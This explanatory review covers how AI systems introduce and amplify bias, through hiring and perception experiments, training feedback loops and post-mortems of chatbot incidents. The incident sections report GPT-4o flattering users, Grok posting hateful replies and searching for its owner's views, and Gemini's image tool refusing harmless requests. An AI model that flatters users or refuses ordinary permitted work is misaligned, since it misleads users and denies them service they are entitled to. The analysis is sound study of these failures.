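Wilson and colleagues tested the safeguard on 528 people from an online panel. Participants read a job description and five résumés, then had four minutes to pick three candidates. Two candidates were White, two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so a careful participant had to choose two candidates of one race and one of the other. All the candidates were men, and their names and club memberships signaled their race.

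Each participant did this four times, first without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. Wilson and colleagues set the moderate level by measuring how strongly three real models favored White candidates, and also tested the reverse preference. The table shows how often the advice favored White candidates and how often participants chose a White majority.

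| Advice | High-status jobs: advice | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: advice | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate, for White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate, against | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe, for White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
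| Severe, against | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

The study's best-known figure, that people followed biased advice up to 90% of the time, comes from the condition with severe bias, where participants resisted the advice in roughly 10–15% of cases. With moderate bias, the realistic level, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the advice, so human review removed little or none of the bias.

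The experiment's design made the AI's advice easy to accept. Because the four main candidates were equally qualified, participants could settle a difficult choice by following a recommendation without picking a weaker candidate. Each participant also saw only one severely biased set of recommendations, which is not enough to reveal a pattern that real recruiters might notice over hundreds of decisions. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that earlier evidence is mixed on whether people reduce or amplify an AI system's bias, and cite one study in which people relied on the advice less once they noticed the bias.

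One possible remedy was an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how closely a person associates race with status. Taking the test before screening instead of afterward made participants up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype. Overall, the effect of the order varied significantly with the job's status, but no individual comparison was significant. Test scores did not predict participants' choices, so any benefit may come from being reminded of stereotypes.

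Rating the AI's advice as poor did little to protect participants from its bias. When the AI was severely biased against White candidates for high-status jobs, participants who gave it this rating were still about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White candidates.

### Learning a bias from a machine

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether following biased advice also changes a person's own judgment. They first showed groups of 12 faces for half a second to 50 people and asked whether each group looked more happy or more sad on average. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their 5,000 answers classified 65% of new groups as "more sad".

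A new set of participants then did the task 300 times. Each time, they gave an initial answer, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. The share of initial answers that were "more sad" rose from about 50% at the start to 61% in the last of six blocks. Participants gave these answers before seeing the classifier's answer for that trial, so they were not simply copying it.

Glickman and Sharot varied both the source of the answers and what they told participants about it, using 50 people in each condition.

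| Source of the answers | What participants believed | "More sad" in first block | "More sad" in last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Human | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| Human | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| Human | Human | No significant rise | Average 51.5% over all blocks |

Both the AI's stronger bias and people's belief that they were dealing with an AI contributed. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI, compared with 11% of disagreements with another person.

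The classifier amplified the bias because the human answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with a 3-point tilt toward "more sad", its answers had the same 3-point tilt. When the labels were random apart from the same tilt, it labelled every group "more sad". The same best-guess effect made image classifiers predict too many women in kitchens.

In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. One algorithm overestimated the figure by about 25 points. After working with it, people's own estimates were too high by 2.7 points, up from 0.6. In a follow-up with more practice, the algorithm induced a bias of 5.0 points, about a fifth of its own bias. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased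 one, although the two effects were equally large.

The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, an image generator that drew financial managers as White men 85% of the time. Participants picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces. They chose the White man 32% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38% afterward. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the share choosing the White man fell from 28% to 27%.

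These experiments did not test how long the learned bias lasts, and none of them used a language model. A chatbot gives reasons and responds to objections, which could make its bias either more persuasive or easier to spot.

### Queries that confirm a belief

A chatbot can also reinforce a belief its user already holds. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In the narrow search effect, people phrase queries in line with their beliefs, and search tools designed for relevance return information that matches those queries. Someone who suspects that coffee is harmful might search for "caffeine health risks" and find an accurate list of risks.

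People's queries lean toward their beliefs, but only weakly. On six topics, the correlation between a person's belief and the direction of their query was between 0.13 and 0.24, and most queries had no clear direction.

Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 774 people to read ChatGPT's reply to one of two opposing queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Afterward, the two groups' beliefs differed by about half a standard deviation on nuclear energy, gas prices and crime rates. The replies had this effect even though they acknowledged the opposing view.

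Query wording probably explains only a small part of why beliefs persist. In a study of Google searches about caffeine, a one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a 0.64-point difference afterward. The direction of the query accounted for just 0.045 of those 0.64 points.

Warning users helped somewhat. In another caffeine study, people who searched for caffeine's benefits ended up 1.67 points more positive about it than those who searched for its risks. Asking them beforehand to imagine the opposite search reduced the difference to 0.87 points. Merely prompting them to do a second search did not help.

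Changing the chatbot was more promising. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people write a question about age and mental ability, and instructed a chatbot to give either the most relevant answer or a balanced one. People who got balanced answers viewed aging more positively (3.98 versus 3.40), and people rated both kinds of answer equally useful. They did not measure whether these views were more accurate, and a balanced answer could mislead people when the evidence is one-sided.

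### How outputs become training data

A model's outputs can reach later models by several routes. People post AI-written text online, where developers collect it. An employer's decisions become records for training the next screening tool. Users' ratings become preference data, which may reward sycophancy. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes a 2026 *Science* paper by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic answers increased users' trust and preference. Poor service can also reduce a group's share of the data. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that keeps underserving a group and so receives fewer of that group's queries to learn from.

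Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when such a loop stays stable. In each round, people label *m* new examples and the current model labels *k*, and the developer then trains a new model on everything collected so far. Let δ be the calibration error, the most by which a model's outputs can differ in skew from its training data. If δ does not increase as the dataset grows, the total amplification never exceeds

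δ × (m + k) / m

The limit is 2δ if people supply half the new labels and 5δ if they supply a fifth. If they supply none, there is no limit.

The calibration error depends on how the model selects its answers. Taori and Hashimoto note that a classifier adds no skew (δ = 0) if it samples answers in proportion to its training data, but overrepresents the majority class if it always outputs the most likely answer.

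They then ran the loop on a real image task, looking at activities for which 60–80% of the labels were female. The average was 70%, but the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, that figure had risen to 97% when the model supplied 80% of new labels, and to 95% when it supplied half. Predictions for activities associated with men became more male. The formula gives no useful limit here, because with δ at 20 points it allows the female share to rise above 100%, to 110% or 170% depending on how many of the new labels the model supplies.

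Taori and Hashimoto also tested GPT-2, an early language model, over 13 rounds in which it wrote 80% of the new text. With top-p sampling, the average number of quotation marks per output, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6. With beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7 and exceeded the predicted limit. Toxic text did not increase under either method.

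### When a small skew grows

An invented example shows what separates a stable loop from a runaway one. Suppose that 55% of the doctors in human-written stories are men, a skew of 5 points from parity, and that every model multiplies the skew in its training text by 1.2. The first model learns from human text alone, so its skew is 6 points. Each later model learns from a new mixture, in which a share *p* comes from the previous model. If that model's skew is *x*, the next one's is

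1.2 × [(1 − p) × 5 + p × x]

The largest possible skew is 50 points, when every doctor is a man.

| Model-written share | Effect on human writers | First model | After 5 more rounds | After 20 more rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 6.0 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 80% | None | 6.0 | 10.4 | 19.4 | 30 |
| 80% | They adopt a fifth of the difference | 6.0 | 11.1 | 27.8 | 50 |
| 90% | None | 6.0 | 12.3 | 50 | 50 |

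If human writers are unaffected, the skew levels off when the amplification factor multiplied by the model-written share is below 1. With a factor of 1.2, the share must be below about 83%. A model that reproduced its training data faithfully would have a factor of 1, and the skew would stay near 5 points whatever the share, apart from random drift.

The third row drops Taori and Hashimoto's assumption that human labels stay the same over time. In the follow-up experiment with moving dots, people adopted about a fifth of the algorithm's bias. If human writers adopt a fifth of the difference between their own skew and the model's, a loop that would otherwise settle at 30 points continues to the maximum.

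The image task roughly fits this rule. The first model doubled the skew, from 20 points above parity to 40. Multiplying this factor of 2 by the model's share of the labels gives 1.0 when the model supplies half of them and 1.6 when it supplies 80%, so neither loop should settle below the maximum. The table illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast, because real amplification factors must shrink as the skew approaches its maximum and developers can filter their data.

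### Feedback loops in language models

Early work on language models mainly studied the loss of variety. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained models repeatedly on generated logic expressions, whose correctness they could check exactly. The outputs remained correct but became less diverse, and fresh data slowed this decline but did not stop it.

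Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) studied social bias directly in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 27,752 human-written biographies, had it write new ones and trained it on those, repeating the process five times. The corpus contained an equal number of biographies for each of 28 professions, but the mix of women and men within each profession remained uneven, so the process could still amplify the association between gender and profession.

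The model wrote its biographies either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a real one or by imitating three examples. The table shows the gap in recall between women and men, combined across professions, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Round | Continuing: gap | Continuing: MMLU | Imitating: gap | Imitating: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
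| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before general ability does. The first round supports this, because the gap grew while knowledge barely changed. But with the first method, the gap increased most after MMLU had fallen considerably. With the second method, the gap returned almost to its starting point as MMLU fell to about the level of random guessing.

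They also report that perplexity kept improving, but they measured it on each round's own training text, which may simply have become more predictable as the model wrote it.

When Proskurina and colleagues instead restarted each round from an earlier version of the model, the gap went from 17.4 to 14.2 to 18.3 in consecutive rounds, so changes of three or four points may be noise. Even so, the gap was larger after five rounds than at the start in all four combinations of writing and training method, though only barely in one.

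Political bias can grow in the same way. According to Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification*, GPT-2 leaned further to the right with each round of training on political news it had generated. Three remedies failed to stop this shift, even when they prevented the general decline in quality. One was deliberate overfitting, which had greatly reduced repetition in Taori and Hashimoto's experiment.

It is much less clear whether commercial models are in such a loop. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that biases compound, so that each new model embodies them more deeply than the last. The hiring audits do not fit this account, since the bias toward White names in GPT-3.5 did not grow in later models and often reversed. Developers change the data and training between generations, whereas the loop experiments keep the procedure fixed.

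### When deployment bias becomes data bias

Feedback loops make it harder to distinguish data bias from deployment-stage bias. Suppose a developer trains a new model on LLaDA's manager stories, in which the default sampler had reduced the share of women to 21%. The new model will learn to write mostly about male managers. An auditor who compares it with its training data will correctly call this data bias, even though LLaDA's sampling rule introduced the skew.

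The classification therefore depends on how far back the investigation goes. The new model's developer has to change the data to repair it, since even a perfectly faithful sampler would now produce 21% women. Preventing the problem would have required fixing the old sampler or keeping its stories out of the corpus. Developers can keep such stories out only if they can recognize machine-written text. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers watermarked their translation system's output for this reason.

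As more training data comes from earlier systems, a skew in a corpus no longer shows that the bias began with people. This also weakens the argument that later stages only expose bias from the data. An experimenter could measure how much skew a model inherits from earlier systems by training two models on the same prompts and human text, adding stories from a faithful sampler to one corpus and stories from a distorting sampler to the other.

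### Human review as a safeguard

A reviewer can catch an obvious error, consider unusual circumstances and take responsibility for a decision. Systematic bias is much harder to catch in individual cases, but pooled records can reveal it. Suppose a screening tool prefers the White applicant in 60% of equally matched pairs. In 20 pairs, a recruiter would see about 12 such preferences instead of the 10 expected from an unbiased tool, which is well within chance. In 2,000 pairs, an auditor would see about 1,200 instead of 1,000, a difference of nearly nine standard deviations.

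Reviewers also see only what the software shows them. Roy and colleagues note that a screening system can influence which applications get attention and how candidates are described before a recruiter looks at any applications.

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's advice should help, but it protects the current decision better than later ones. Glickman and Sharot's participants answered before seeing the AI's advice and kept their own answer in about two-thirds of disagreements with the AI, yet their initial answers became more biased over time.

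Unaided human judgment can be biased too, so it is not a neutral standard. Wilson and colleagues' participants treated the groups about equally without AI, but real employers in the callback experiments favored White applicants. Where people are biased, an unbiased tool could make decisions fairer, and an accurate one could improve its users' judgment, as it did in the moving-dots experiment.

An employer could have people who do not use the tool review a random sample of applications. Comparing their choices with those of the regular reviewers would show how far the tool had shifted decisions. Their choices would also provide new human labels for retraining. In the invented feedback loop, if human writers are unaffected, raising the human share of the data from 20% to 50% lowers the eventual skew from 30 points to 7.5.

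## Incident reports from deployed chatbots

Public chatbot failures show how whole systems behave with real users, which most experiments leave out. If a chatbot's answers become skewed after a company changes one part of it, and recover when the company undoes the change, the change probably caused the skew. This before-and-after comparison is rough because companies often change several parts at once and users' questions vary from day to day, especially after the first bad answers become widely known.

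The main evidence about an incident is usually the company's own post-mortem. Only the company has the full change log and can rerun the system with one part removed, so it is well placed to say what changed and when. Its account is weaker evidence for ruling out other causes, because a company has an incentive to blame something small that it has already removed, and outsiders can rarely repeat its tests.

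### Grok in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people who tag it on the social network X. On July 4, 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved it significantly. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over that weekend xAI changed Grok's public system prompt to include instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

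xAI blamed a later change, in a statement quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to the surrounding code brought back a set of old instructions. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and associated Jewish surnames with extremism. In a letter that Senator Hickenlooper's office (2025) published, members of Congress from both parties wrote that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope over 100 times in an hour.

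The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Counting from 11 p.m. Pacific, that period ended at 3 p.m. Pacific (6 p.m. Eastern) the next day, which matches Czopek's account of roughly when Grok first disowned the posts.

xAI looked for the cause with ablations, tests that remove one part of a system at a time, and blamed three of the restored lines. One told Grok to be blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to reinforce whatever earlier posts in a thread had expressed, including hate speech.

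### Whether the model also played a part

xAI also stated that the update was "independent of the underlying language model", in words that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces. Read narrowly, this means that the update did not alter the model's weights. That is plausible, since the trouble began within hours of a change to other software. Read broadly, it means that the model did not contribute, which doesn't follow. The ablations varied the instructions and kept the model the same, so they could not measure the model's share.

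Others thought that training had played a part. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Ian Bicking, who argued that a prompt tweak can't push other companies' models into racism and Nazism, so if one did this to Grok, xAI must have taken a looser approach to safety. An expert whom Czopek interviewed said that xAI had trained Grok partly on posts from X, but that one sentence in a prompt can also fundamentally change a chatbot's replies. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and compliance is partly a result of training.

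This evidence does not come from a controlled test. xAI named the instruction lines it blamed, but its statement did not say how often Grok gave hateful replies with and without them. An experimenter could give the restored instructions and the same threads to Grok and several other models. If only Grok praised Hitler, the failure would come from an interaction between the instructions and something particular to Grok's model. If the others did too, the instructions and threads would be enough to explain it.

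The recovery doesn't isolate the cause either, because xAI removed the old code, reworked the rest of the system and, on July 9, replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4. The best-supported conclusion is that the restored lines triggered the failure. The extremist posts mattered as well, since an instruction to match a thread's tone does little harm in a harmless thread. How much the model contributed remains unknown.

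### Edits to Grok's prompt in February and May

In February 2025, users asked xAI's chatbot Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and had it show its reasoning. They found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer confirmed that an employee had added the instruction, and the company removed it.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone made what xAI called an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to an xAI statement quoted by VentureBeat. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI then restored the earlier prompt. An instruction about one subject explains why a chatbot would suddenly keep raising it in unrelated conversations far better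 than training does.

In another reply from mid-May, Grok doubted that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. The instruction about South Africa is a less convincing explanation for this reply, because it would not obviously lead to Holocaust denial. The members of Congress wrote that xAI had blamed an unauthorized modification for this too, but The Decoder (2025) reported that the company had not clarified whether the two incidents were connected.

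### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

Grok 4 showed a bias that its visible instructions did not call for. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) asked it for a one-word answer about which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. It searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, then answered "Israel". MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that when the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked about the conflict, 54 of the 64 citations concerned Musk's views.

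The hiring audits found that a model's stated reasoning can be misleading, but the searches were recorded actions. The system prompt, which Grok readily displayed, called for sources that represented all sides and did not mention consulting Musk. Willison's best guess was that the model had connected its own name with xAI and xAI with Musk, so it searched for Musk's views when asked for its own.

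Rewording the question gave this guess some support. When Willison asked Grok whom "one" should support, rather than whom it supported, Grok ran broader searches and wrote a long comparison of the arguments. But he tried this only once, and Grok's behavior varied between runs. Another user saw Grok search for its own past statements and answer "Palestine".

xAI's explanation was close to Willison's. On July 13, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) recounts, the company said that it was working on a fix to the underlying model. Two days later, it announced a new line in the prompt, telling Grok to rely on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A prompt can suppress a habit that began elsewhere, so even a successful prompt fix doesn't show that the prompt was the cause.

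xAI corrected a second problem at the same time. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. The July 8 failure had become material for retrieval, and a different model was repeating it.

### Google's correction that went too far

The Gemini app's image generator failed because of an attempt to prevent bias. Google paused its pictures of people in February 2024, three weeks after launch. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want players of only one ethnicity. But the tuning did not account for requests where a range would be wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. The model also became more cautious than Google had intended and refused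 some harmless requests.

The right reference distribution depends on the request. For "someone walking a dog", a mix of the world's people is a reasonable reference, and a model that draws only White people is biased relative to it. For a historical scene, the reference is the historical record. Applying the same correction to both requests reduces bias in the first but introduces it in the second.

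Raghavan's account is credible because he, a senior vice president at Google, had little reason to invent an embarrassing mistake by his own company. However, it includes no test results, and the word "tuned" does not specify the stage at which the new skew was introduced. The skew came from training if Google trained the image model further, or was implementation bias if hidden instructions added ethnic variety to users' requests. Google built the feature on an existing model, Imagen 2, which is consistent with either explanation.

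### GPT-4o and the ratings of its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed this to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) found that explanation thin but welcomed the next one, comparing it to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

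OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains models on several reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

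Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked it. None of the checks required before release measured sycophancy. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded, so it was poorly suited to detecting flattery.

The reversal also involved two changes. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to reduce the harm quickly, and began restoring the old model on Monday. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that might explain the flattery. But the emergency edit would have made the prompts differ whatever had caused the flattery. Running each model with each prompt would separate the effect of the model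 from that of the prompt.

### Data, algorithm or user?

The GPT-4o update is hard to assign to a single category of bias. Users rate the model's outputs, which suggests user-introduced bias. Once OpenAI trains on the ratings, any preference for flattery in them is a data bias. The weight OpenAI gives the ratings is part of the training procedure, which suggests algorithmic bias.

In an invented example of how the three combine, OpenAI's other signals score an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score the honest answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.8. Each answer's total reward is a weighted average of its two scores.

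| Weight on users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 70% | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The ratings are the same in every row, but flattery wins only in the last. Training then favors it, and if the penalty for departing from the earlier model is weak, a small advantage can become a near-certainty. The result depends on the ratings as well as the weight, because if users had rated the two answers equally, no weight below 100% would have made flattery win.

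In the real update, OpenAI introduced the ratings signal and its weight together, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much each contributed to the flattery. Training new versions on the same ratings with different weights would show this. "User-introduced" is the least useful label here because the updated model also flattered people who had never rated an answer. Users who did rate answers were reporting whether they liked them, and OpenAI used their approval as a measure of quality.

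### A habit that spread from one personality

In April 2026, OpenAI explained an incident whose cause is better documented, although the skew was in style and disadvantaged no group. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the growing use of metaphors about goblins and gremlins by the company's models. After GPT-5.1 came out, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%.

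The first clue was that the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Its responses had about 78 times as many mentions each as the rest of ChatGPT's. OpenAI then compared outputs for the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creatures higher.

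OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without it. Some of the models' own outputs had also become examples for later training, so the habit could reinforce itself through a feedback loop like the one described earlier. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

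These findings are consistent with one another and include figures, so the attribution is better supported than in most post-mortems. Training the same model without the Nerdy reward would have tested this more directly, but OpenAI did not report doing so. The case matters for bias because a reward meant for one setting changed answers in others. If a reward slightly favored a stereotype, its effect might spread in the same way, and a company that tested only the original setting would miss it.

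### Conflicting answers from America.gov

On September 29, 2026, the US government launched America.gov, a chatbot for federal information that runs on Gemini and Grok. At first it answered that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election, contradicting President Trump. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reported that the chatbot began refusing such questions while Trump was still speaking at the launch. The article's headline blames the White House, but the reported observations show only that the answers changed.

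The next morning, Axios journalists asked about the election and got refusals in some places and answers in others. The original answers had returned by the time Lotz (2026) published the results in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*. Someone may have changed the instructions. Experts Lotz consulted also suggested that the question might be close to the system's limit for political topics, so that chance decided each reply, or that Gemini and Grok might handle it differently. The site may also reuse a stored answer for up to two hours.

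On September 30, the chatbot still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), so political protection doesn't fully explain the pattern. The White House said only that it would continue to update the site.

Repeating one question every few minutes from several places would have narrowed the possible causes. Chance should produce a steady mix of answers and refusals, while stored answers should produce identical replies for up to two hours. A new instruction should cause an abrupt change for everyone once the stored answers expire.

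### How strong each attribution is

| Incident | What changed | What stayed fixed | Who noticed | How it was reversed | Strength of the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini images, 2024 | Tuning to show a range of people | Unclear; the feature used Imagen 2 | Users | Google paused images of people | Moderate: a credible admission without test results |
| Grok, February 2025 | One line in the prompt | Apparently the model | Users | xAI removed the line | Strong: users read the instruction and xAI confirmed it |
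| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Reward signals, memory and data | Apparently the pretrained base model | Some testers before release, then users and staff | Prompt edit, then rollback | Strong for the whole update, weak for each part |
| Grok, May 2025 | The prompt | Apparently the model | Users | xAI restored the prompt | Strong for South Africa, weak for Holocaust denial |
| Grok, July 2025 | Old instructions returned | The model, according to xAI | Users and staff | xAI took the bot offline and removed the code | Fairly strong for the trigger, none for the model's share |
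| Grok 4's searches, July 2025 | A new model | No clean comparison | Users | xAI added an instruction | Strong that it happened, moderate for the cause |
| Goblins, 2025–2026 | A reward for one personality | The tasks, when OpenAI compared outputs | Users and staff | OpenAI removed the reward, filtered data and added an instruction | Fairly strong, but without a retraining test |
| America.gov, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Journalists | Answers returned within a day or so | None |

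### What published system prompts let outsiders check

After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub. This lets outsiders look for slanted instructions, as users had already done in February, and rerun old instructions.

New York Times reporters sent 41 political questions to Grok through its API under the prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By July 11, changes to the prompt had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Answers on social topics such as abortion still leaned left. A version for businesses, which runs without these prompts, was more neutral.

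This is the best outside evidence that xAI's instructions changed Grok's political slant, because the questions stayed the same while the prompts varied. The inference depends on the API having served the same model throughout, and on that model matching the one behind the public bot.

The rerun also depends on the published prompts being complete, and for the July failure they were not. Willison first suspected two lines in the public prompt, including the one about politically incorrect claims, but xAI then blamed lines that had never appeared in its published history on GitHub. Willison noted that xAI was updating the prompts there by hand. A company can also leave out the prompts for whole products. 404 Media reported that Grok's website had exposed prompts for several personas, including one told to be a "crazy conspiracist".

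Even a complete prompt reveals little about training. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes that xAI had disclosed little about Grok's training data or alignment methods. Reading GPT-4o's prompt would not have revealed the new reward signal either.

A prompt can still be a sign of a problem in the weights. Before OpenAI explained why its model kept mentioning goblins, the researcher Ethan Mollick noticed an instruction about them in the prompt for Codex, the company's coding tool, and guessed that the model must otherwise mention them a lot. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes his post. OpenAI later published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so anyone can compare the same model's answers with and without it.

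Willison recommended that xAI update its public prompts automatically whenever it deploys new ones. The record would be more useful if it also included the time of each change, the model version and the sampling settings. Continued access to old versions would let outsiders repeat a company's tests. With such a record for July 8, outsiders could have run the same threads through Grok 3 with and without the restored lines, and through other companies' models.
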